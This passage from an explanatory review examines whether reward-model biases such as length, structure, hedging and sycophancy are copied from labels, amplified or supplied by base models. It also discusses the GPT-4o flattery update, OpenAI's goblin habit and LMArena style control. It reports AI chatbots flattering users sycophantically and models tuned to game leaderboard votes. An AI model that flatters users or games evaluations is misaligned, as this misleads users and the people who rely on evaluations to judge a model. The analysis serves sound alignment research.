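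One-word answers are a more serious concern, because preference data consists mostly of longer answers, and a single word with no supporting argument may give the base model unusual influence. Christian and colleagues also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens, using an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. They found similar patterns, such as "LOVE" scoring highly again. But the searches they describe used a Gemma-based reward model, so they don't show whether the difference between Gemma and Llama persists in longer answers.

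Eisenstein and colleagues provide better evidence on longer answers. They trained reward models on the same labels after separate pretraining runs. When one reward model picked the best of several summaries or chatbot answers, reward models from the same pretraining run scored its choice higher than those from other runs did. A different random seed in pretraining was enough to affect which full-length answers scored well, so it would be surprising if base models from different companies had no effect. However, the experiment doesn't show that the effect concerns values.

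*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward scores depend on how typical an answer is of a particular language model. For 4,800 ordinary answers, the study calculated how much more probability each of ten language models assigned to an answer than the other nine did. All five reward models tested gave systematically higher or lower scores to answers typical of particular language models. The correlations between this relative probability and the reward score averaged only about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairings of reward model and language model. These preferences could come from the base model or from training data written by those language models, and the study did not separate the two.

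The reward models in the controlled experiment were also small, at 2 to 3 billion parameters. A larger model might learn more from the same labels. But the agency and communion difference appeared in public reward models of up to 27 billion parameters, and the difference between "Freedom" and "Love" grew with the size of the base models. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the disagreement between pretraining runs persisted as they increased model size from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. These results don't show how much data a much larger reward model would need to overcome the influence of its base model.

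The training method may matter more than size. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the base model's weights and learns a compact correction to them. This uses fewer computing resources than updating every weight, but it limits how the model can change and might preserve biases that full training would remove. The paper does not compare the two methods. Eisenstein and colleagues found an effect of pretraining without using low-rank adaptation, so the method is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it could still affect the size of the gap and the number of labels needed to close it.

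### Where the labels are silent

A defender of the strong form could reply that annotators comparing recipes and computer code rarely reveal whether they value freedom above love. The reward model still gives both words a score, and those scores come from what the base model learned from its training text. On this view, the data contained no preferences on the subject for the reward model to distort.

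This account of the experiment is reasonable, because the base model can determine preferences that the labels leave unspecified. It also fits the finding that more comparisons narrowed the gap between Gemma and Llama, since a larger dataset probably contains more indirect evidence about such values. But it still implies the main point, that the reward model has preferences its labels did not supply.

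How these preferences survive is still unclear, and the paper leaves the mechanism to future work. The layer that produces the score is new, so the base model can only influence the score through the internal states that this layer reads. Perhaps the layer learns to give high scores to states associated with a good answer, and Gemma's state after "Love" already resembles those more than Llama's does.

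Reward models can also show political preferences that their labels did not obviously teach. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, starting from three sizes of an older base model called Pythia. They used four datasets of facts and removed the little political content they found. They then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size.

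The bias usually grew with the size of the base model even though the facts stayed the same, so the labels alone can't determine it. A simple model that used only short word sequences did not show a similar pattern on three of the four datasets, so differences in wording probably don't explain most of the bias. Inheritance from the base model isn't an obvious explanation either, because earlier research that Fulay and colleagues cite found that base models tended to lean right before fine-tuning. They leave the source of the bias open. One possibility is that a base model has learned which political views tend to appear alongside accurate statements, so rewarding accuracy also rewards those views.

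On subjects that the labels cover well, the preference data can matter much more than the base model. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models with different base models, datasets and settings. With one 8-billion-parameter base model, switching preference datasets raised accuracy at picking on-topic answers from 71.3% to 93.7% and lowered accuracy on factual questions from 74.3% to 62.9%. Starting from later versions of the same language model made less difference, at most 7.4 points for on-topic answers and 2.7 points for factual questions. In mathematics, however, reward models based on Qwen2.5 7B did better than even much larger Llama-based ones, and there was no clear trend across preference datasets. These results concern ability more than values, but they suggest that the relative influence of labels and base model varies by subject.

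### The base model's second influence

A base model can affect a chatbot through the policy as well as through the reward model. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, trained policies from Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using all eight combinations of the two base models, two preference datasets and two training methods. Each policy then chose what to say to, for example, someone whose cake deserved only one star out of five. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each policy gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to care about one or the other.

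The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, much as in the experiment with reward models. As expected, Anthropic's HH-RLHF led policies to put more weight on kindness, and UltraFeedback, which emphasizes truthfulness and following instructions, led them to put more weight on information. With either dataset, though, policies based on Qwen still put more weight on information than those based on Llama.

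Murthy and colleagues measured policies, so their results can't show that reward models inherit values. In the reinforcement learning runs, every policy trained against the same reward model, so the differences between Qwen and Llama must have entered some other way. The drift penalty is one likely route.

The two influences can add up. Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often worked badly when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, and they recommended choosing both from the same lineage. That may improve performance, but the two models are then likely to share the same tilt. Suppose "Love" and "Freedom" are the only two possible answers, and a reward model scores "Love" 0.41 higher. At an optimization strength of 5, a policy that initially chooses "Love" 75% of the time ends up choosing it 96% of the time. With the same reward model, a policy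 from another base model that starts at 25% ends up at 72%.

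## Comparisons of trained reward models with human judges

A reward model can get preferences from its base model that no annotator supplied. Designers usually start from a particular fault, such as a bias toward lists or flattery, and want to know where it came from. The reward model may have learned the bias from the labels at about the same strength, amplified a mild tendency in them, or acquired a preference that the labels lack. To tell which, researchers need to know how strongly the training labels favour the feature, how strongly the reward model favours it, and which answer people choose when two answers differ only in that feature.

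### Rewriting answers to isolate a feature

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compares reward models with human judges on length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims with little detail). GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question, rewrote it to add one feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. In one example of jargon, a plain sentence about healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

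Each feature had 100 questions. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions contained an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and the vagueness questions were about research on language technology. Three people judged each pair of responses, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork dataset, then scored the same pairs.

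The paper reports two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature wins. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the human majority's choice lower than the alternative.

| Feature | Skew, reward models | Skew, people | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below people | About 50% | 40.6% |
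| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Under 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% |

The reward models' choices were close to people's on structure and sycophancy. On the other three features, the models chose the version with more of the feature much more often than people did. One of these features was jargon, which most people disliked. The models chose the version with more jargon close to half the time (47.5%), so they had failed to learn that dislike rather than learned to favor jargon.

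People and a reward model can also favor a feature at similar rates but disagree on many individual pairs. If each picks the sycophantic version half the time and their choices are unrelated, they will disagree on 50% of pairs. They actually disagreed on 40.6%, which is only a little better. For structure, both picked the structured version about nine times in ten, so unrelated choices would give only 19% disagreement. For jargon, unrelated choices would give 49% disagreement, and the reward models did no better.

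Some of the disagreement between the reward models and the human judges arises because the judges disagreed with each other. The paper's agreement rates imply that all three judges made the same choice on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs, so three other people might often have produced a different majority. The judges were unanimous on 57% of the vagueness pairs, but the researchers judged those pairs themselves because the questions needed expert knowledge, and they knew what they were testing.

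### What the training labels favoured

The researchers also examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the training data. An answer was labelled as preferred 65.5% of the time when only it had a list or similar structure, and 54.4% of the time when only it had jargon.

The gap between 65.5% and the reward models' 89.5% doesn't show that training strengthened the preference for structure, because skew measures how often one version scores higher, not by how much. A reward model that learned the 65.5% rate exactly would give structure a bonus of 0.64. If nothing else differed, it would score the structured version higher every time, for a skew of 100%. Taking a majority of three people exaggerates a mild preference in a similar way. Structure therefore looks like a copied bias. Testing whether training also strengthened it would require comparing the average score difference with 0.64, but the paper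 reports only how often one version outscored the other.

Averaged across the five features, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with winning for people (−0.12) and positively for the reward models (+0.36). The paper describes the features as "nearly three times more predictive" of the models' choices, but this understates the contrast because the signs are opposite. Structure was an exception to the average pattern, as more of it correlated with winning for both people and the models.

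For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the training labels and the new judges' choices correlated similarly with the feature. Since those judges mostly picked the shorter answer, the labels probably didn't favour length either. The preference for length may therefore be a bias that originated in the reward models, or one they learned from something that accompanies length in the data. The paper concludes that reward models magnify subtle patterns in their training data. Jargon doesn't fit this conclusion well, because the labels slightly favoured it but the reward models did not on the isolated pairs.

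### Who labelled the training data?

There is a more basic problem with blaming the learning algorithm for these mismatches. For four of the five features, the judges were people in the United States and Britain whom the researchers recruited on Prolific, and they had nothing to do with the training labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* refers to those labels as human preferences, but most of them were not. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list where the data came from:

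| Source | Pairs | How the preferred answer was decided |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie, four synthetic datasets | 59,539 | Scores from ArmoRM, another reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4's judgment |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People's ratings of helpfulness |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | A rule: refuse harmful prompts, answer harmless ones |

Liu and colleagues list WildGuardMix as human-annotated, but its labels record whether a prompt is harmful and whether an answer refuses, and the rule turns those labels into preferences. If WildGuardMix is excluded, about 9% of the pairs have preferences based on people's judgments of the two answers. The four reward models used a slightly later version of the dataset, which has 77,004 usable pairs according to *BiasReducer* (2026). *RM-R1* (2025) reports the same numbers of HelpSteer2 and WildGuardMix pairs for that version, so the human share can't have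 changed much.

ArmoRM scored five answers to each Magpie prompt, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring became the chosen and rejected answers. Liu and colleagues noticed that it often scored answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters above answers from models with 70 billion, and suspected a bias. They lowered the smaller model's scores by 0.1 when selecting which pairs to keep, but did not change which answer ArmoRM had chosen within each pair.

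The gap between the reward models and the new judges could therefore be a gap between ArmoRM and people. In that case, the reward models might be faithful compressions of the preferences of their annotator, ArmoRM, which is itself a reward model, and a better learning algorithm would not help. Designers who wanted human preferences would still have an annotation gap. Results for AI judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* make this explanation more plausible. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic version roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Scoring the same rewritten pairs with ArmoRM would be an easy way to test the explanation.

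*RM-R1* reports that in the Skywork data, every pair from one Magpie source has a stray formatting marker in the rejected answer but not in the chosen one. The marker normally opens a turn in a conversation, and these pairs make up about 30% of the dataset. A reward model can predict their labels from the marker alone, without judging the answers. If it learns to penalize the marker, it fits the labels, but the penalty may not reflect a preference of any person or of ArmoRM. The pairs are mostly about mathematics and code, so a reward model that takes this shortcut may also learn less about what makes a good answer in those subjects.

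### What a thousand counterexamples can change

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also tried to remove the biases. It took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer. The chosen answer was still labeled as preferred, so each new pair showed an answer with the feature losing to one without it. The paper then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature. For structure and jargon, a quarter of these examples were ordinary Chatbot Arena comparisons.

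The changes below are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

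The reward models clearly improved on both measures only for vagueness and jargon. They chose long answers less often after the extra training, but they disagreed with people about as much as before over which long answers were worth choosing. There was little to correct for structure and sycophancy, and the extra training may have moved the reward models slightly away from people on these two features. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on the general benchmark RewardBench hardly changed.

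A thousand examples is little more than 1% of the original data, so a small number of labels can evidently override a bias. As with the relabelled LMArena votes, this doesn't show that labels were the only cause. The test may also overstate how well the method works, because GPT-4o added the features to both the training and test answers using the same instructions. The reward models may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of sounding vague or technical. Padding and jargon written by people would be a harder test.

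### Testing reward models on their own annotators

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, avoided the mismatch between judges and annotators by testing each reward model on held-out choices from the same pool of people who supplied its training data. They used PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment, in which people wrote prompts and chose between the answers themselves.

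Their measure is counterfactual memorization, which is how much better a reward model predicts a particular label when that label was in its training data:

$$\text{memorization}=\mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c\succ y_r)\mid\text{pair in training}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c\succ y_r)\mid\text{pair held out}\big]$$

Here $y_c$ is the answer the person chose and $y_r$ is the one they rejected. If reward models give the chosen answer a 90% chance of winning when trained on the pair and 40% when trained without it, the score is 0.5. A score near zero means the reward model could already predict the choice from other people's labels, or that it never learned to predict it.

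The researchers drew 25 training subsets from each dataset, with every pair in 20 of them, and trained a reward model on each subset, starting from Llama 3.2 1B. They kept each person's choices together, so no reward model was tested on choices by someone whose other choices it had trained on. Then they trained a small network to predict the memorization scores from 84 features of the answers and from what the datasets record about people and models, and estimated how much each contributed.

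In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which of 21 language models had written the answers. The reward models never received this information, but they could apparently recognise the language models' styles, and they ranked the 21 in much the same order as people did. The reward models predicted unseen choices badly when a usually popular language model's answer lost, but they memorised such choices as exceptions when trained on them.

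In Community Alignment, the reward models had to memorize the choices of people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. But nearly all of this group had joined in a second recruitment wave, which the dataset's creators added to include more people with less education. Since education and recruitment wave almost coincide, the data can't show which of them matters. Either way, a reward model trained on the first wave alone would have predicted these people's preferences poorly, and a test on first-wave choices would not have revealed this.

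Length and compliance showed the same pattern as model identity. Reward models predicted unseen choices well when the longer or more compliant answer won, but had to memorize cases where a short answer or a refusal won. Verhoeven and colleagues call this overgeneralization, meaning the reward models apply simple rules too widely.

That may be right, but a faithful reward model would show the same pattern. Suppose people choose the longer answer 60% of the time and nothing else about the answers predicts their choice. A reward model that learns this rate exactly gives the chosen answer a 60% chance when the longer one wins and 40% when the shorter one wins. If memorizing raises both to 90%, the memorization scores are 0.3 and 0.5, so the exceptions look harder even though the reward model hasn't exaggerated the preference for length. To establish overgeneralization, one would need to show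 that the reward models favour unseen long answers more than annotators do.

Sycophancy played a small part. The reward models predicted unseen choices less accurately when only the chosen answer accepted the user's framing without question, so they don't seem to have learned a general rule favoring such answers.

The study also found that pairs with a large difference in the person's ratings were memorized most, although memorizing subtle or disputed cases would be more useful. For PRISM, this is partly because the training loss was designed to produce a wider score gap on those pairs. The researchers trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on unseen choices was best after one, so ordinary reward models probably memorize less. A smaller repeat of the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model pointed to the same features.

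### Biases with a right answer

When one answer is correct and the other is wrong, a reward model that prefers the wrong one has made an error no matter who judges it. *One Bias After Another*, presented at ICML in 2026, tests five reward models on such pairs. Three belong to a later Skywork series and share a training recipe but not a base model. The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older model from 2023 based on DeBERTa, a much smaller language model.

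The length test used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong solution, a correct one of similar length, and a padded version of the correct one that was almost three times as long. The DeBERTa model picked the correct solution over the wrong one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. It picked the padded solution over the wrong one 83.7% of the time, apparently because the padded solution was longer.

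By contrast, padding lowered the accuracy of the four newer models, by 7.5 points in the least affected model and from 81.2% to 56.2% in the Allen Institute's. The models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and the researchers think this went too far. People also dislike padding, so it is reasonable to give a padded correct solution a lower score, but designers who put correctness first would not want it ranked below a wrong answer.

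Hedging had a large effect on every reward model. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Hedging generally did not raise the scores of wrong answers either. On the mathematics questions, four of the five models scored a hedged wrong answer above a direct one less than 6% of the time. This penalty for hedging is consistent with Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which answers that expressed uncertainty won less often, but the study did not check the preference labels used to train these five models, so the source of the penalty is uncertain.

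The accuracy of some reward models also depended on where the correct option appeared in a question's list. The DeBERTa model favoured the last option, and the newer models tended to favour the first. Annotators have no obvious reason to want this, so it is a good candidate for a bias that was not in the training data, though data in which correct options often came first could also produce it.

To test sycophancy, the researchers kept only the questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models switched to the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Among the three Skywork models, the rate was 24% for the one built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, 31% for the one built on a Llama model of the same size, and 43% for the one built on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. If all three were trained on the same data, the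 labels alone can't explain these differences.

### Why hedging yields to a simple correction and sycophancy does not

The same study tries to remove each bias without retraining. The researchers averaged a reward model's internal state, a long list of numbers $h$, over answers with a feature, such as hedging, and over the same answers without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction $p$ that stands for the feature. They then removed the part of each state that lies along it:

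$$h'=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

If the score is a weighted sum of the state, $r=w\cdot h$, the new score is $r-(p\cdot h)(w\cdot p)$. The correction subtracts more from answers that have more of the feature, in proportion to how much the reward model rewarded it. If the reward model penalized the feature, the correction adds to the score.

This almost eliminated the hedging penalty, which ended between −3.6 and 1.8 points in the five models. With padded solutions, the Allen Institute model's accuracy recovered from 56.2% to 75.5%. Order effects shrank in only some models. The length correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than a point. When the reward models chose among 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, their average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

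For sycophancy, by contrast, the correction made the Allen Institute's model less responsive to the user in general. On one set of general knowledge questions, the model accepted a wrong suggestion 36.2% of the time, down from 50.0%. But when the model had been wrong and the user was right, it accepted the user's answer only 37.2% of the time, down from 82.6%.

A hedged answer and a direct one have the same content, so a reward model loses little when it stops responding to hedging. It loses more when it stops responding to agreement, because users are often right and the direction for agreement overlaps with information the model uses to recognise good answers. A correction that lowers the score of every agreeing answer also penalises agreement with users who are right. To avoid this, the correction would have to depend on whether the user is right, as the sycophancy penalty proposed by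 Shapira and colleagues does.

How easily this method removes a bias doesn't show where the bias came from, since labels and base models could each produce a simple direction or a tangled one. Lamparth and colleagues show that a correction of this type always reduces the measured reliance on the feature to zero on the answers used to estimate it, so success on a test set can mislead. *One Bias After Another* partly addresses this by testing its length correction on new prompts and with best-of-N, but it did not train a policy on any of the corrected rewards.

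### Whose opinions do reward models match?

For questions without a right answer, researchers can measure whose opinions a reward model's scores most resemble. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven public reward models to score the possible answers to 493 American survey questions, converted each model's scores into percentages, and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

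How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. The ranking of groups by how well they were matched was more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The best-matched groups included people from the American South and people with less formal education. Elle tested stereotypes separately and found that they varied from one reward model to another. Describing a group in the prompt and asking the model to answer as a member barely improved the match.

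The stable order of the groups may be partly an artefact of the method. A reward model that gives all the options similar scores ends up with nearly equal percentages, which will be closest to those of the groups whose members disagree most. Several such models would rank the groups alike without sharing any opinions. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, from reward models that are now old, and did not compare the models' opinions with the labels they were trained on, so the study doesn't show whether the models copied their opinions from those labels.

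### Copied, strengthened or invented

The table lists these biases and some from earlier experiments. Its last column shows how strong the evidence is for where each bias came from. This evidence is often weaker than the evidence that the bias exists.

| Bias | Verdict | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of refusing unsafe requests | Copied | Swapping 1,000 LMArena labels greatly reduced it | Strong |
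| Bold text and lists, when planted | Copied | Only the planted labels changed | Strong |
| Structure, in Skywork-trained models | Copied | Labels, reward models and new judges all favoured it | Moderate |
| Styles of particular language models | Copied, perhaps applied too widely | Reward models and people ranked 21 models similarly | Moderate |
| Sycophancy | Partly copied | Several datasets favour agreement, but reward models with a shared training recipe differ | Moderate |
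| Hedging penalty | Copied or strengthened | Labels in HH-RLHF lean the same way | Weak |
| Length | Varies by model | Some reward models favour padding more than people do, and newer ones penalize it even in correct answers | Weak |
| Vagueness | Strengthened, invented or copied from AI labels | Reward models favoured it much more than the researchers who judged it | Weak |
| Indifference to jargon | Unclear | New judges disliked jargon, but the mostly AI-made labels slightly favoured it | Weak |
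| Order of options | Probably invented | No obvious reason for annotators to want it | Weak |
| Agency or communion | Supplied by the base model | Same labels and settings, different base models | Strong |
| Opinions of particular groups | Unknown | No comparison with the training labels | None |

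## Reports from deployed systems and public voting

Companies that run chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, far more than any study can recruit. Their reports can show which biases remain after full training and how people react to them in daily use. But a company usually changes several things in one update, keeps its training data private and decides what to publish. These reports can therefore establish that a released model had a bias, and sometimes which reward favoured it, but rarely whether the bias was already in the annotators' labels.

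### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon complained of absurd flattery. As a joke, one user proposed opening a cafe that serves soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

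OpenAI then published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 29, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), from May 2, describes the training in more detail. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

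Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including those for behaviour. Users also liked it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares it with the current one. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that these users were also more likely to come back every day. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its written specification for model behaviour already discouraged it.

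Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says the testers were more concerned about its tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

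Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results are good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and emphasise long-term satisfaction more when using feedback.

### Inherited bias or poor weighting?

OpenAI's explanation is mostly about how it weighted the rewards. Changing only the weights can turn a reduction in flattery into an increase. As an invented example, suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 below a frank one, and the thumbs reward scores it 0.6 above. If the thumbs reward has a fifth of the total weight, flattery lowers an answer's combined score by 0.12. At an optimization strength of 5, a policy that starts out flattering users 20% of the time ends up flattering them 12% of the time. If the thumbs reward has half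 the weight, flattery raises the combined score by 0.15, and the rate rises from 20% to 35%.

But this can only happen if the thumbs reward already favours flattery. OpenAI says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", but gives no figures for how often users gave flattering answers a thumbs-up. The A/B test is better evidence that the preference came from users, since a mere quirk of a reward model would not have appealed to them. However, the new version also differed from the old one in other ways, and users may have preferred it for those.

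The case also fits Shapira and colleagues' prediction that rewards will be more sycophantic when the labels come from the people who wrote the prompts. Someone who clicks thumbs-up is rating an answer to their own question, usually without a second answer to compare it with.

The new reward is unlikely to be the whole cause, because the problem started earlier. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Those updates included the March version that OpenAI restored.

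The most likely explanation is that the thumbs reward inherited a bias towards flattery from users' clicks, and that OpenAI weighted it too heavily, so it overcame another reward that opposed flattery. Retraining the model without the thumbs reward would test the effect of the weighting. Comparing users' reactions to flattering and frank answers to the same prompts would test whether the clicks were biased. OpenAI's accounts report neither experiment.

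### Tracing goblins to a reward

A year later, OpenAI published much better evidence about a more trivial habit. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was even bigger with GPT-5.4.

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including one called "Nerdy". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which made goblins about 78 times as frequent per response as they were elsewhere. The Nerdy instructions asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed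 to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred, and describes a feedback loop that could spread it further. In this loop, the reward leads the model to mention goblins more often, some of its outputs become example answers for later training, and training on those answers makes goblins still more common. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers for GPT-5.5. It also identified similar habits involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

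OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered out training data that contained the creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

This is stronger evidence than the GPT-4o accounts, because OpenAI compared the reward's scores for outputs with and without the habit. It is still not a controlled experiment, which would require training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI also doesn't explain how it built that reward. If it trained the reward on people's choices, those people may have liked the goblins. If a language model graded answers against a description of the personality, it may have treated any mention of a goblin as playful, and the bias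 would not have come from preference labels because there would have been none.

The feedback loop also complicates audits of preference data. OpenAI warns that outputs containing a rewarded habit can end up in later preference data. If goblins then appear more often in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, an auditor might conclude that annotators like goblins. A reward model trained on that data could faithfully reproduce the preference, even though an earlier reward had helped put it in the data.

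*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and three other organisations, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could show how much of the trait's growth is due to a particular reward.

### What voters on LMArena reward

LMArena's votes are a more public source of evidence about what users like. The site ranks language models with a Bradley–Terry regression that gives each model one score. In 2024, some users wondered why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran the site, adds style to the regression:

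$$P(A \text{ wins})=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_j\gamma_j z_j\Big),\qquad z_j=\text{normalized}\left(\frac{f_{j,A}-f_{j,B}}{f_{j,A}+f_{j,B}}\right)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' scores, and $f_j$ is an answer's length or its number of headers, lists or bold passages. Dividing by the sum makes the differences relative, so a gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40.

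Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If normalizing means scaling each difference to a standard deviation of one, an answer that is one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal answer wins about 56% of the time. When the regression left out length, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, which means that much of their apparent appeal came from the length of the answers that contained them.

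Controlling for style changed some ranks considerably:

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for length and formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 10 |

Since each model has its own score, the length coefficient measures whether the same model does better against the same opponent when its answer is relatively longer, not just whether better models write longer answers. This doesn't prove that voters like length itself, because a model that explains its reasoning may give an answer that is both longer and better, as LMSYS acknowledges.

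Designers also have to decide which effects of style to remove. A numbered list can make a recipe easier to follow, so subtracting its effect could remove part of what makes the answer good. LMSYS acknowledges that choosing what to control for is partly a matter of interpretation.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and tone, using a language model to classify tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. LMArena suggests this is probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. These win rates don't control for other features. In the full regression, tone had a much smaller effect than length, and the number of emojis had almost no effect.

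Voters can also favour an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes an experiment, begun in March 2026, that turned 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier messages. Arena now corrects its rankings for both biases. A reward model that scores one answer at a time can't learn to prefer the left side, so with random placement this bias only adds noise to the labels. But it could learn to prefer answers that sound like the rest of the conversation, and some voters may have had good reason to want this.

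### The Llama 4 dispute

LMArena's rankings are valuable publicity, so developers have a reason to tune models for its voters. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, but Meta had submitted an "experimental chat version" that differed from the model it released to the public. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version dropped to fifth under style control and the standard version later ranked 32nd. LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version, which gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons.

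In a statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also updated its policies. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's defence that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions and that the model's name included the word "Experimental". But The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said in January 2026 that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

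Style control moved the experimental version down only three places, so length and formatting probably don't explain most of its lead over the standard version. Tone may explain more, since the experimental version also fell when LMArena controlled for tone and emojis along with style. But ranks can make small differences look large, because many models have similar scores. The published comparisons also can't show how Meta tuned the experimental version, or whether some of its answers were better in substance.

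### What voters like and what developers ship

Meta had a version that LMArena voters ranked second but released one that ranked 32nd. It may have had good reasons, since long, chatty answers can be a nuisance to programmers who build a model into their own software. Voters and designers can also differ on safety. For example, LMArena voters prefer answers that comply with unsafe requests over refusals.

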